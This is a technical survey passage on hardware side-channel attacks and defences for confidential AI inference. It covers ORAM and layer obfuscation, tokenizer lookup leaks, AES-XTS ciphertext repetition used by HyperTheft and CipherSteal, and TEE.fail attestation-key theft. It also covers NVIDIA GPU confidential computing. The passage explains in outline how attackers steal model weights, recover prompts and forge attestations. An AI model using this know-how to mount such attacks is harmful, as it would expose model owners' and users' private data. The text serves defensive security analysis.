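Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is the strongest defence against an observer of addresses. It moves and re-encrypts data so that any two access sequences of the same length look alike. The simplest version, square-root ORAM, stores the data and some dummy blocks in a secret order. The chip also keeps recently read blocks in a small private store called a stash.

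For example, a memory might hold nine real blocks and three dummies in slots 1 to 12. To read block 5, the chip first searches the whole stash. If the block isn't there, the chip uses a secret key to calculate that it is in slot 11, reads that slot and puts the block in the stash. If the program requests block 5 again, the chip takes it from the stash but also reads an unused dummy, so that someone watching the memory traffic can't tell that the request was a repeat.

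| Block the program wants | In the stash? | Slot the observer sees | Contents of the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 11 | Block 5 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | Dummy |
| 2 | No | 7 | Block 2 |

The observer sees three different slots in an effectively random order. The chip has reached its limit of three accesses (the square root of nine) and must reshuffle the entire memory under a new key, which causes a long delay if the memory is large.

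Tree-based ORAM spreads the work across accesses. It stores the blocks in a tree and assigns each to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read one block, the chip fetches everything on its path, assigns the block a new random path and writes the data back. A tree for about a million blocks has 21 levels, so if each node holds four blocks, one read fetches 84 blocks.

According to Liu and colleagues, any ORAM needs at least log *N* accesses for each one the program makes, where *N* is the number of addresses. A 140 GB model fills about 2.2 billion cache lines, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 31. With 31 times as many accesses, reading the weights would take more than two seconds per token if it normally takes 70 milliseconds. Using 4 KB blocks helps little because it reduces the logarithm only to 25. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a slowdown of about ten times for one existing ORAM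 system.

ORAM also leaves the number and timing of accesses visible. A pause between bursts of traffic could show where a layer ends, unless the chip sends requests at a constant rate.

### Blurring the layer boundaries

A neural network doesn't need everything ORAM provides, because it reads most of its weights only once per inference. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffle data occasionally instead of on every access. The steps of the shuffle look the same whatever the new order is, so an observer can't tell where each value went. After the shuffle, reading a value takes only one access.

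Their design shuffles the addresses that the chip uses around each layer boundary, choosing the start of the shuffled region at random. It adds dummy accesses until the chip has read and written every address in that region once. The compiler also scatters all the network's data across memory, so that weights and activations no longer occupy contiguous ranges.

The researchers measured the protection by how many sets of equations an attacker must solve and how many candidate structures remain. Without protection, the four test networks required four to nine sets of equations. With all three measures, both numbers rose by many orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the shuffled region's maximum size multiplied them by a roughly constant factor. In simulation, shuffling up to 64 addresses at each boundary increased memory accesses by an average of 4.5%, and shuffling up to 512 increased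 them by 39%.

These counts probably overstate the security. When addresses are shuffled within a region of 512, an attacker can still tell where a layer ends to within about 0.1% of the 401,408 outputs in the earlier example. Thousands of structures may fit the approximate numbers, but few have conventional channel counts such as 64 and 128. An attacker can also still recognise most weights after the data is scattered, because the chip never writes them.

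Che and Wang likewise object that shuffling can't hide reads that follow writes. They also argue that the chip would need an impossibly large table to track the shuffled addresses, but this seems mistaken, because Liu and colleagues calculate each new address with a keyed formula instead of looking it up.

### Splitting layers and keeping part of them on the chip

DNNCloak, Che and Wang's own design, adds false layer boundaries instead of hiding the real ones. It divides each convolutional layer into a random number of smaller steps. Each step processes part of the input but also reads back the previous step's output, which it doesn't need, so that an observer sees what looks like the start of a new layer.

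The chip disguises the sizes by keeping a random portion of each layer's output in an extra 16 or 32 KB buffer, so only the rest appears on the bus. DNNCloak also adds dummy accesses during pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values. In Che and Wang's tests, convolutional layers made about 95 memory accesses per millisecond and pooling layers about 32, a difference that could reveal the layer type.

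| Average steps per AlexNet layer | Possible original structures | Accuracy after training on the observed structure |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 24 | 57.3% |
| 8 | 553 million | 43.6% |
| 16 | 89 billion | 11.6% |
| 32 | 12.8 trillion | 0.9% |

The accuracy figures are for sorting images into 100 classes, so the last figure is no better than guessing. With 32 steps per layer and a 32 KB buffer, the structural protections made memory accesses take 26% longer on average across four simulated networks.

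The number of possible structures is right only if the attacker can't tell which steps belong to the same layer. But every step in a layer uses the same filters, which DNNCloak keeps on the chip to save traffic, so the chip fetches new weights only when a real layer begins. Randomising the addresses doesn't hide this, because an observer can still see that the chip is reading addresses it hasn't used before in that inference. Che and Wang do not test an attacker who uses this clue.

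### Disguising the network itself

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) changes the network instead of the hardware, so it works on existing GPUs. The tool applies eight kinds of change that leave the network's answers the same. For example, it can split a layer in two, insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged, duplicate existing channels, or surround a small filter with zeros. A search program tries many combinations and selects those that most confuse an attacker while keeping the network's running time within a chosen limit.

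In the designers' tests, the simulated attacker had exact measurements of each GPU operation. On larger image classifiers, the best version of the attack had an error rate of almost zero before the tool's changes. With the changes, its error rate on ResNet-18 rose to 2.44, or 44 corrections for 18 layers, while inference took only 2% longer. In a separate test of layer dimensions, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to the attacker to have 207 and 93, and that layer took 2% longer to run.

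Che and Wang point out that the disguised network produces the same outputs as the original, so an attacker could steal the disguised version instead. This applies to an attacker who already has the weights, but one who has only the architecture must train the network. Ahmadi and colleagues found that the disguised networks they tried did not learn at all in 30 passes through the data.

Ahmadi and colleagues showed that the disguise can be reversed. The search tends to make similar choices for similar networks, and anyone with the tool can generate examples of networks before and after the changes. Their attack, NeuroUnlock, uses these pairs to train a model that translates a disguised architecture back into the original, much as other models translate between human languages. It reduced the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.2 on 200 randomly generated networks and from 0.64 to 0.31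 on four standard classifiers.

The NeuroUnlock paper also proposed ReDLock, which chooses its changes at random to avoid a pattern that a model could learn. NeuroUnlock's error rate against ReDLock was about 0.6, but the protected networks took twice as long to run. In the same tests, NeurObfuscator made networks 37% slower, far more than the 2% in its designers' best-known example. Adding only fake traffic adds less overhead but gives little protection. Random noise of 5% to 30% raised DeepSniffer's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16.

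Another test by Ahmadi and colleagues raises doubts about how much a secret architecture protects. They used several networks to design images meant to fool a VGG-11 classifier:

| Network used to design the images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original VGG-11 | 98% |
| VGG-11 as disguised by NeurObfuscator | 0.3% |
| VGG-11 as recovered by NeuroUnlock | 75% |
| GoogleNet, a public architecture | 14% |
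| Inception-V3, a public architecture | 48% |
| ResNet-34, a public architecture | 88% |

An attacker who ignored the memory traffic and picked ResNet-34 would have done better than one who recovered the architecture with NeuroUnlock. This result depends heavily on which public network the attacker chooses, but it suggests that hiding the architecture is a weak defence against this kind of attack.

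### Packing sparse data into equal bins

According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, none of the earlier structural defences stops HuffDuff. For example, padding a layer with zeros doesn't change the number of non-zero values. Their own design, SparseLock, hides that number by compressing each tile, encrypting it and packing several tiles into a fixed-size bin, which the chip always fetches whole.

Suppose a 1,024-byte bin holds three compressed tiles of 310, 450 and 240 bytes. An observer sees one 1,024-byte transfer, even if a change to the input adds ten bytes to one tile. This usually hides the small differences that HuffDuff counts, although an extra byte can occasionally push a tile into another bin.

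Shrivastava and Sarangi measured the remaining leak with randomness tests and Fisher information, a statistic for how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. It sets a limit on the attacker's precision:

variance of the estimate ≥ 1 ÷ Fisher information

If one observation has a Fisher information of 0.0001 about a layer's number of channels, any unbiased estimate from it has a variance of at least 10,000, so its typical error is at least 100 channels. Fisher information is a better measure than a count of possible structures because it also covers an attacker who wants only an approximate answer. But it adds up over independent observations, and a hundred of them would reduce the lower bound on the typical error to ten channels. A small leak therefore matters more if the attacker can run the network many times.

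The security argument also depends on the difficulty of working out which tiles are in which bin. That problem is hard in general, but this doesn't prove it is hard for every network's data, and an attacker may not need the exact arrangement.

SparseLock ran about 47% faster than DNNCloak, mainly because it compresses data more effectively. The paper also gives the improvement as 1.71 times, so the exact gain is unclear.

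### When the architecture is already public

Many developers start from a public model and change only its weights. Disguising the layers of such a model protects little, because an attacker can look up the architecture. If the network also reads the same addresses in the same order for every input, the traffic reveals nothing about the weights or the input, so encryption and tamper checks provide most of the protection.

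Memory traffic still reveals information when it depends on the input. In a network with dynamic pruning, an attacker who sees only which calculations the chip skips can train a model to predict the network's answer for each input much more accurately than guessing. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from language-model servers that save work in a similar way.

Models that choose a subset of their weights for each token have the same problem in principle, because an observer of the addresses can see which weights were chosen. Reading all the weights for every token would hide the choice, but for DeepSeek's V4 Pro it would require about 33 times as much weight traffic. A busy server already hides some of the detail by processing many users' tokens together.

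### How table lookups reveal prompts

A language model needs a tokenizer to turn text into numbered tokens. The tokenizer usually runs on the host's processor and looks up pieces of the prompt in tables, so the memory addresses it reads depend directly on what the user wrote.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, explain how the leak works in the most common type of tokenizer, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces. For the word "BPE" with a space before it, the tokenizer looks up the space and the three letters, then each neighbouring pair to find out which to join first. If its next lookups involve the space and "B" as a single piece, an observer knows it has just joined them. The joining rules are public and always give the same result, so the observer can follow the process to the end and recover the text.

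TDXRay, a 2026 attack, did this on Intel TDX, which encrypts and isolates whole virtual machines. The attacker controlled the host but could not read the virtual machine's memory. After finding the tables, the attacker reconstructed prompts over 90% similar to the originals. The tables stay in place until the program restarts, so one search is enough for many prompts.

The model's answers can leak when the host turns tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) uses traces in the processor's cache to reconstruct the output of models running on ordinary laptops and desktops. The attack works under default settings and against two widely used software libraries, so it affects many applications.

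### Making the lookups oblivious

The tables are tiny compared with a model's weights, which makes ORAM more realistic here. But ordinary versions are still slow, as Lee and colleagues found with the tokenizer for Llama 3.1:

| Method | Tokenizer time, compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1 times |
| Square-root ORAM without the reshuffling | 3.6 times |
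| Running the tokenizer on the GPU | 631.7 times |

Tree-based ORAM made the wait for the first token 3.1 times as long on average. Square-root ORAM would be fast enough if reshuffling did not delay lookups. Because the tables never change, the OTRO design can avoid this delay by keeping 26 to 40 copies of them, each in a different secret order. When one copy reaches its lookup limit, OTRO switches to the next and reshuffles the first in the background.

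OTRO also enlarges the stash, so each copy can serve 16,000 to 20,000 lookups instead of fewer than 900. It divides long prompts into chunks, and the GPU starts on one chunk while the host is still tokenizing the next. This gives the host more time for reshuffling.

Lee and colleagues tested a working version in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For three of the four models, it took 2% to 4% less time than the unprotected system to produce the first token from a 100,000-word prompt. Part of that gain comes from processing the prompt in chunks, which an unprotected system could do too. For 2,000-word prompts, it took about twice as long as the unprotected system, though still only about a quarter of a second.

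The fourth model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts above 16,000 words. Its GPU work finished so quickly that the host didn't have time to reshuffle the tables. The extra copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory. Protecting the output adds much less overhead, because the model produces only one token every few tens of milliseconds. Tree-based ORAM can keep up with that rate, and it added less than 1% to the time between tokens.

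OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads but not the length of the prompt. In a test with 20,000 real prompts, an observer who knew only the length could narrow down the prompt a user had sent to about 46 candidates on average. Knowing the exact number of lookups reduced this to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to round that number up, which brings the average back to about 46 candidates.

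Longer prompts are easier to identify because fewer of them share the same length. Above 500 bytes, length alone left only about two candidates. A real attacker would face far more than 20,000 possible prompts, but might have a short list, such as a set of standard forms or leaked documents. Padding prompts to a few standard lengths would make such a list less useful.

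## What repeated ciphertext reveals

Like the addresses, the ciphertext on a memory bus can leak information, because an attacker who can't decrypt it may still notice when it repeats. Counter mode prevents repeats by changing the version number at every write, but most server processors use AES-XTS, a deterministic mode in which the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

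### Why servers dropped version numbers

Intel's SGX originally used version numbers and a hash tree to prevent replay. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021) explains why the server version uses neither. SGX began on PCs, where it guarded small secrets such as fingerprints and passwords, but cloud customers wanted to run whole applications inside it. To cover more memory, Intel could have kept more of the tree on the chip, but the protected memory grows only in proportion to the on-chip storage. It could also have added levels to the tree, but then the processor would have more data to fetch.

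*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that encrypted memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB with the move to servers. An eight-way integrity tree needs eight levels to cover 512 MB and twelve to cover 1 TB, and 56-bit version numbers for 1 TB would take up about 110 GB. Intel removed the tree, leaving only the small delay of the encryption itself.

The replacement, AES-XTS, works essentially like this:

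*C* = AES(*K*, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

As before, *P* is the plaintext, *C* the ciphertext and *K* the key. *T* is a number the processor derives from the address, so two copies of the same data at different addresses look unrelated once encrypted. But *K* and *T* stay the same from one write to the next, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA, which all isolate virtual machines, as also using deterministic encryption.

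Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the new server design no longer provides integrity or replay protection against an attacker with access to the hardware. It still provides both, along with secrecy, against malicious software, because access rules inside the chip enforce them. The design does keep data secret from an attacker with hardware access, but only if that attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing.

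### Watching a value return

Suppose a program writes to the same 16-byte block four times. The letters in this table stand for different ciphertexts:

| Write | Value | With AES-XTS | With a version number | What AES-XTS reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | E | Nothing yet |
| 2 | 7 | B | F | The value has changed |
| 3 | 7 | B | G | The value is the same as before |
| 4 | 0 | A | H | The value has returned to its first state |

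An observer of AES-XTS ciphertext learns only whether two values written to the same address are equal. This is a milder failure than a repeated keystream, which reveals their XOR. But if the observer knows one of the values, a match reveals the other. Software often fills new memory with zeros, so the first ciphertext at an address probably encrypts zeros, and any later repeat of it there does too.

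Repeated ciphertext reveals little about weights because the software writes them once, when it loads the model, so during inference there is no second ciphertext to compare with the first. If a developer later loaded a new version at the same addresses under the same key, an observer could see which blocks had changed, but not how they had changed.

Cryptographic keys are much more exposed because software often processes them a few bits at a time. For example, if a program adds each bit of a key to a running total, an attacker can tell that a bit is 0 when the total's ciphertext stays the same and 1 when it changes. Since 2021, researchers have used this principle to recover keys from real cryptographic software on AMD servers.

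Activations fall between the two. The processor rewrites them for every input, but two 32-bit numbers seldom match by chance. Most of the repeats come from the zeros that functions such as ReLU produce:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum before ReLU | −2.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Value written | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Ciphertext, if the memory held zeros | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |

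The observer learns which sums were positive, and this depends on both the input and the weights. Four such numbers share one 16-byte block, and checking the ciphertext only at the end would show a single change, so the observer has to check it after every write.

### Building a substitute model

HyperTheft uses a record of which memory writes changed the ciphertext to build a model that does the same job as the target, without recovering the target's weights. Yuan and colleagues designed it for AMD SEV, where a malicious host could read a virtual machine's encrypted memory through software. The attacker needs to know what kind of input the network takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. They don't need to know its architecture or send it any queries.

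The attacker trains their own networks on different tasks with the same kind of input and records the networks' memory writes. They then train another network, called a hyper-network, to turn each record into weights that perform the corresponding task. Given a record from the target, the hyper-network produces weights for a substitute model. If the target has two classes, one run is enough. If it has more, the attacker needs a run for each class, so they have to wait until the target has processed an example of every class.

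These results are for ResNet image classifiers that were 90% to 95% accurate:

| Task | Accuracy of the substitute | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 86–89% | 50% |
| Small photographs, two classes | 78–82% | 50% |
| Photographs, ten classes | 68–73% | 10% |
| Photographs, ten classes, with 21 substitutes voting | 91–94% | 10% |

The voting substitutes all came from the same records, with a little randomness added each time.

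These results are remarkable given that each write reveals only one bit, but they come from emulated records. SEV-Step, the tool that can follow individual writes on AMD servers, did not work with the latest firmware, so Yuan and colleagues logged the writes with Intel Pin, a program-analysis tool. Pin gave identical results on the programs they could check. For vision transformers, a larger type of image network, they used CipherLeak, which works on AMD servers but records only the last writes to each memory page. In those tests, they recovered only the attention layers and assumed the rest was public. No classifier had more than ten classes, so the experiments do not show that the method could copy a large language model.

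The substitute is also a good starting point for further training on the target's answers. An attacker who started from the recovered weights could match the target's accuracy using about 15% as many queries as the target had training images, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, point out that HyperTheft is hard to use on Intel processors because even an administrator can't read the ciphertext of SGX memory. An attacker would need physical access to read it. Their own attack on SGX doesn't use ciphertext. It interrupts the program after each instruction, measures how long the instruction took and infers the network's layers from the pattern of these times. It needs no physical access, and better memory encryption would not stop it. The attack recovered architectures with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy across three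 machine-learning libraries.

Park and colleagues suggest that their attack could strengthen HyperTheft by supplying the architecture. The benefit would probably be small. Knowing the architecture raised HyperTheft's ten-class accuracy to 77–83%, but a deeper generic substitute did about as well without that information.

### Reconstructing the inputs

*CipherSteal* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of record to reconstruct the images or videos that users send to a network. The attacker still doesn't need the architecture or weights, but must first run their own images through the target and record the resulting writes. The attacker trains a second network on these examples to turn a record into a blurred picture, then uses an image generator to search for a realistic picture that matches it when blurred.

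Because the generator fills in missing detail, a convincing picture may still be wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared each recovered image with 100 candidates of the same class, one of which was the original. This table shows how often the original was the closest match, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time:

| Images | What the attacker had | Emulated records, compiled / PyTorch | CipherLeak records, compiled / PyTorch |
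|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Photographs of other people | 87.3% / 70.1% | 51.2% / 49.3% |
| Chest X-rays | Images of 7 of the 14 diseases | 84.5% / 63.9% | 26.3% / 26.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5 of the 10 digits | 96.5% / 63.8% | 37.7% / 35.8% |

The CipherLeak tests used vision transformers and the others used smaller networks, so the recording tool alone does not explain the difference in results. With emulated records, networks compiled into stand-alone programs leaked more than those running in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the compiled programs using memory more compactly. Videos were harder to recover, and the match rate was 51.5% for compiled networks and 37.2% for PyTorch.

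The CipherLeak results are the better guide to present risk, and they are still serious for private photographs or medical images. Routine updates don't help much either, because fine-tuning that changed about 80% of a network's weights left the recovery rate almost unchanged. An attacker would not have to repeat the preparation after such an update.

### Making repeats less common

Both papers propose adding a tiny random amount to each activation before the processor writes it to memory. Changing even the last bit of a 32-bit number gives the whole block a new ciphertext, and networks tolerate small errors well. Neither paper tests how much noise would be enough. The method would suit 8-bit activations less well, because the smallest possible change is much larger and values already repeat more often. It would also turn zeros into non-zero numbers, which an accelerator could no longer skip.

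Software can also keep more values in the processor's registers, fill new memory with random numbers instead of zeros, and combine neighbouring steps so it writes fewer results. But a partial fix may only move the leak elsewhere. In programs from the TVM compiler, combining ReLU with the preceding layer removed many of the repeats, but others appeared when a later step copied the zeros into newly cleared memory.

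Processor makers have tried to hide the ciphertext from the host. Intel TDX returns zeros when outside software tries to read a protected virtual machine's memory, and AMD added a similar feature, called ciphertext hiding, to its Zen 5 server processors. Neither feature hides the ciphertext from someone with a probe on the memory bus.

### Stealing the key behind attestation

Earlier work estimated that equipment for watching a server's memory bus cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment. Their attack, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025. It requires physical access and control of the operating system.

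The researchers used it on a fully updated Intel server to steal the key used to authenticate the machine's attestations. When the processor signs something, it uses a secret number to select entries from a small table of precomputed values. Repeated ciphertexts reveal which entries it selected, and therefore the number. The researchers needed to observe only one signature to recover the key.

Anyone with that key can sign a statement that a program is running inside a TEE, whether or not it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a forged TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. Using both attestations, they ran two applications outside any TEE, including a language-model interface, and still passed NVIDIA's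 attestation checks.

Repeated ciphertext can expose weights that never change if it lets an attacker forge an attestation. A developer who protects a model with attestation sends the decryption key only to machines that pass. An attacker with a forged attestation can request that key and decrypt the exact weights, which is far more damaging than obtaining an approximate copy with HyperTheft.

AMD servers are vulnerable to the same interposer. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding. They do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, which a separate security processor handles.

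However, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the secret behind that key without touching the hardware. They attacked EPYC Milan, an older AMD processor and the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version by hashing a root secret repeatedly, with more rounds for older versions. Hashes can't be reversed, so a key stolen from old firmware should not reveal a newer one. Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to extract the root secret, from which they could calculate the key for any version. A server could then report updated firmware while running a vulnerable release.

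### Redirecting addresses with Battering RAM

The interposer in TEE.fail only observes the bus. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, uses one to change where data goes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the attack makes several addresses lead to the same physical location in DRAM. The processor treats these addresses as separate, but a write to one also changes what the processor reads from the others.

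An attacker can use this overlap to replay a block's old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly at its original address because AES-XTS has no version number. Johnson and colleagues had warned that overlapping addresses could let an attacker replay data and insert code into a protected program. Server SGX therefore marks each line of memory as protected or unprotected, and its firmware checks for overlaps within the protected region at start-up. Johnson and colleagues also wrote that no additional hardware could detect those internal overlaps while the machine was running. An interposer can therefore avoid detection by waiting until after the start-up check to redirect addresses.

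### Outside whose threat model?

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its official response to TEE.fail, that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, and says that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, cannot fix the memory encryption engine in existing chips.

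Chuang and colleagues reply that many people use TEEs because they don't trust whoever operates the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that passes attestation, wherever it is. BuilderNet, one of the systems the researchers attacked, processes millions of dollars in value each month. Flashbots, a company involved in BuilderNet, notes that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage.

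The vendors stated the limits of their products, and Intel's 2021 paper describes this weakness quite precisely. But a customer checking an attestation sees only that the machine is genuine and up to date.

### Would fresh encryption be enough?

Changing the ciphertext at every write would remove the leak that TEE.fail, HyperTheft and CipherSteal exploit. Sakurai notes that the PC version of SGX resisted such attacks for this reason, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. To change the ciphertext at every write, servers would need new processors and space to store the version numbers for 1 TB of memory.

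A processor could store each version number beside its data, as SEAL does, and leave out the hash tree. That would hide repeats from an attacker who only watches. Battering RAM could still restore an old block together with its old number, so stopping that attack also requires replay protection. Inference accelerators can avoid the problem by calculating version numbers on the chip, but server processors can't.

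### Proving where a server is

Until the hardware changes, customers can look for evidence that a server is somewhere an attacker can't attach an interposer. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the TEE's attestation to a second one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what software a machine starts and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the customer checks that both attestations describe the same machine.

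The researchers, most of whom work at Flashbots, built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary records of software loaded after start-up. The researchers also assume that the provider won't attack its own data centre, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. Sakurai cites delays of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM.

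Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. An organisation signs a certificate listing the unique ID of each processor it manages. The customer performs the usual attestation, then checks that the processor's ID appears in one of these certificates. If an attacker steals a key from a server at home, Intel's or AMD's certificate still ties the key to that server's processor, whose ID the organisation has not certified.

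In tests on Intel TDX, this check added about 5 milliseconds, or 36%, to the time taken to verify an attestation. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate itself if it sells a server or suspects an attack. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors, and AMD can issue attestation keys tied to a particular cloud provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to inspect a server in person, and a majority must approve each addition.

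All these systems depend on the organisation's physical security, including during delivery and repairs. Someone who extracted an attestation key from an endorsed server once could use it elsewhere until the organisation noticed and withdrew the certificate. Resetting a server's keys when it arrives reduces the risk from earlier tampering. Endorsement gives little protection against software attacks like Shen and Qin's if a dishonest administrator can install old firmware on an endorsed machine.

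Proof of location therefore works best for a developer who rents servers from a provider it already trusts. It doesn't protect a valuable model installed on a customer's own server, because the customer would be the one vouching for the server's physical security.

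## Data-centre GPUs and memory inside the package

The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks both need a memory socket for their interposers. A data-centre GPU has no such socket for its HBM, which sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA relies on this difference to protect data in HBM. Its confidential computing mode encrypts data entering and leaving the package, but on at least one generation of GPU the weights inside HBM are plaintext.

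### What confidential computing mode protects

The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a confidential computing mode, which NVIDIA released to early users in 2023. The host's processor must be able to isolate a virtual machine, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The processor also blocks the GPU from accessing the virtual machine's memory, so the GPU and the virtual machine exchange data through a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of host memory that holds only ciphertext. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, encrypts the weights and puts them in the buffer. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them and stores the plaintext in HBM. According to NVIDIA, the driver also encrypts and signs the commands and programs it sends to the GPU.

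The cipher is AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with an authentication tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the sender uses a new counter value for each message. The receiver checks each message against its own count instead of trusting a number sent with it, so a replayed message fails the check. Like an accelerator that computes its own version numbers, this scheme needs no hash tree.

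The GPU protects its memory with access control. Hardware firewalls stop the host and other GPUs from reading protected memory, and the firmware erases that memory before another customer can use it. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which could serve as a side channel. The customer's virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before using the GPU, though a stolen attestation key can defeat that check.

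Large models need several GPUs, connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs leaves those links unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, has hardware to encrypt them, but the software came later. In August 2025, protected virtual machines were still limited to one Blackwell GPU each, according to the release notes from NVIDIA (2025). A user later confirmed in the company's forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200 GPUs were working with encrypted links. Vera Rubin, the newest generation, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs.

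| Generation | Link to the host | Links between GPUs | Contents of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably plaintext |
| Vera Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not stated |

### Is HBM encrypted?

Two papers disagree about the last column. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but leave its contents in plaintext.

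NVIDIA says in its documents that the HBM in the H100, a Hopper GPU, "is not encrypted" and that the GPU computes on plaintext data in its memory.

The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. The August 2025 release notes cover both the B200, which has HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has its memory on separate chips outside the package. They describe confidential mode in almost the same words for both, but only the RTX PRO 6000 entry adds that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory. If the B200 also encrypted its memory traffic, its entry would probably include a similar statement. Asad and Grunseid provide little evidence to the contrary, because they measured speed and did not test any security property.

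NVIDIA lists encryption on Vera Rubin's links between processors, between GPUs and to other devices, but does not mention the HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the system "protects" GPU memory, which could mean access control alone. VentureBeat reports that Rubin encrypts every bus, a broader claim than either NVIDIA page makes. Unless NVIDIA says otherwise, it is safer for developers to assume that Rubin's HBM is unencrypted.

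### Why trust memory in the package?

Each stack of HBM3e, the memory used in Blackwell GPUs, connects to the processor through 1,024 very fine data wires inside the package. HBM4, used in Rubin, has twice as many. An attacker would have to open the package, tap those wires without breaking them, and record data at several terabytes per second. This is far harder than fitting an interposer under a memory module.

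NVIDIA claims only that HBM is secure against "everyday physical attack tools", and Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. This is a judgement about what attackers can afford, and such judgements can become outdated when attacks get cheaper, as TEE.fail's low-cost interposer showed. HBM's construction makes a similar fall in cost less likely, but a very valuable model could justify spending much more on an attack.

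Encrypting HBM would help against someone who taps the wires or removes a memory stack. It could also help against a cold boot attack. The firmware already erases GPU memory at start-up, but if an attacker skipped that step, a new key at each start would make the old contents unreadable.

Memory encryption would do much less against an attacker who got past the firewalls while the GPU was running. Jain and colleagues are right that an attacker who bypasses the firmware could read plaintext weights even in confidential mode, but encryption would not prevent this if the memory controller decrypted data for any permitted request, as it does on the Jetson boards. Without authentication tags, encryption would also fail to detect weights altered by Rowhammer.

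### What the Blackwell benchmarks found

Confidential mode leaves arithmetic and HBM access at full speed, so nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. In a paper dated June 2026, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured the slowdown on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each model with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs each time.

| Model and software | GPUs | Throughput lost |
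|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified software, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified software, 2,048-token answers | 8 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified software, 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% |

The second row covers ten combinations of prompt and answer length. In a separate test that varied the number of simultaneous requests, the same model lost at most 0.6%. Most training steps took 11% to 13% longer in confidential mode, but one 8-bit configuration took 24% longer. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so small differences between the better results mean little.

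Most of the delay on one GPU comes from commands. The host starts each small program on the GPU with a separate command, which takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid put the number of commands at about 185 per step for a model with 9 billion weights, running in vLLM. The expected delay is therefore:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

Each step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, which matches the rule. But the rule is only approximate. A synthetic test with 181 commands took 3.7 milliseconds longer with protection, or about 20 microseconds per command.

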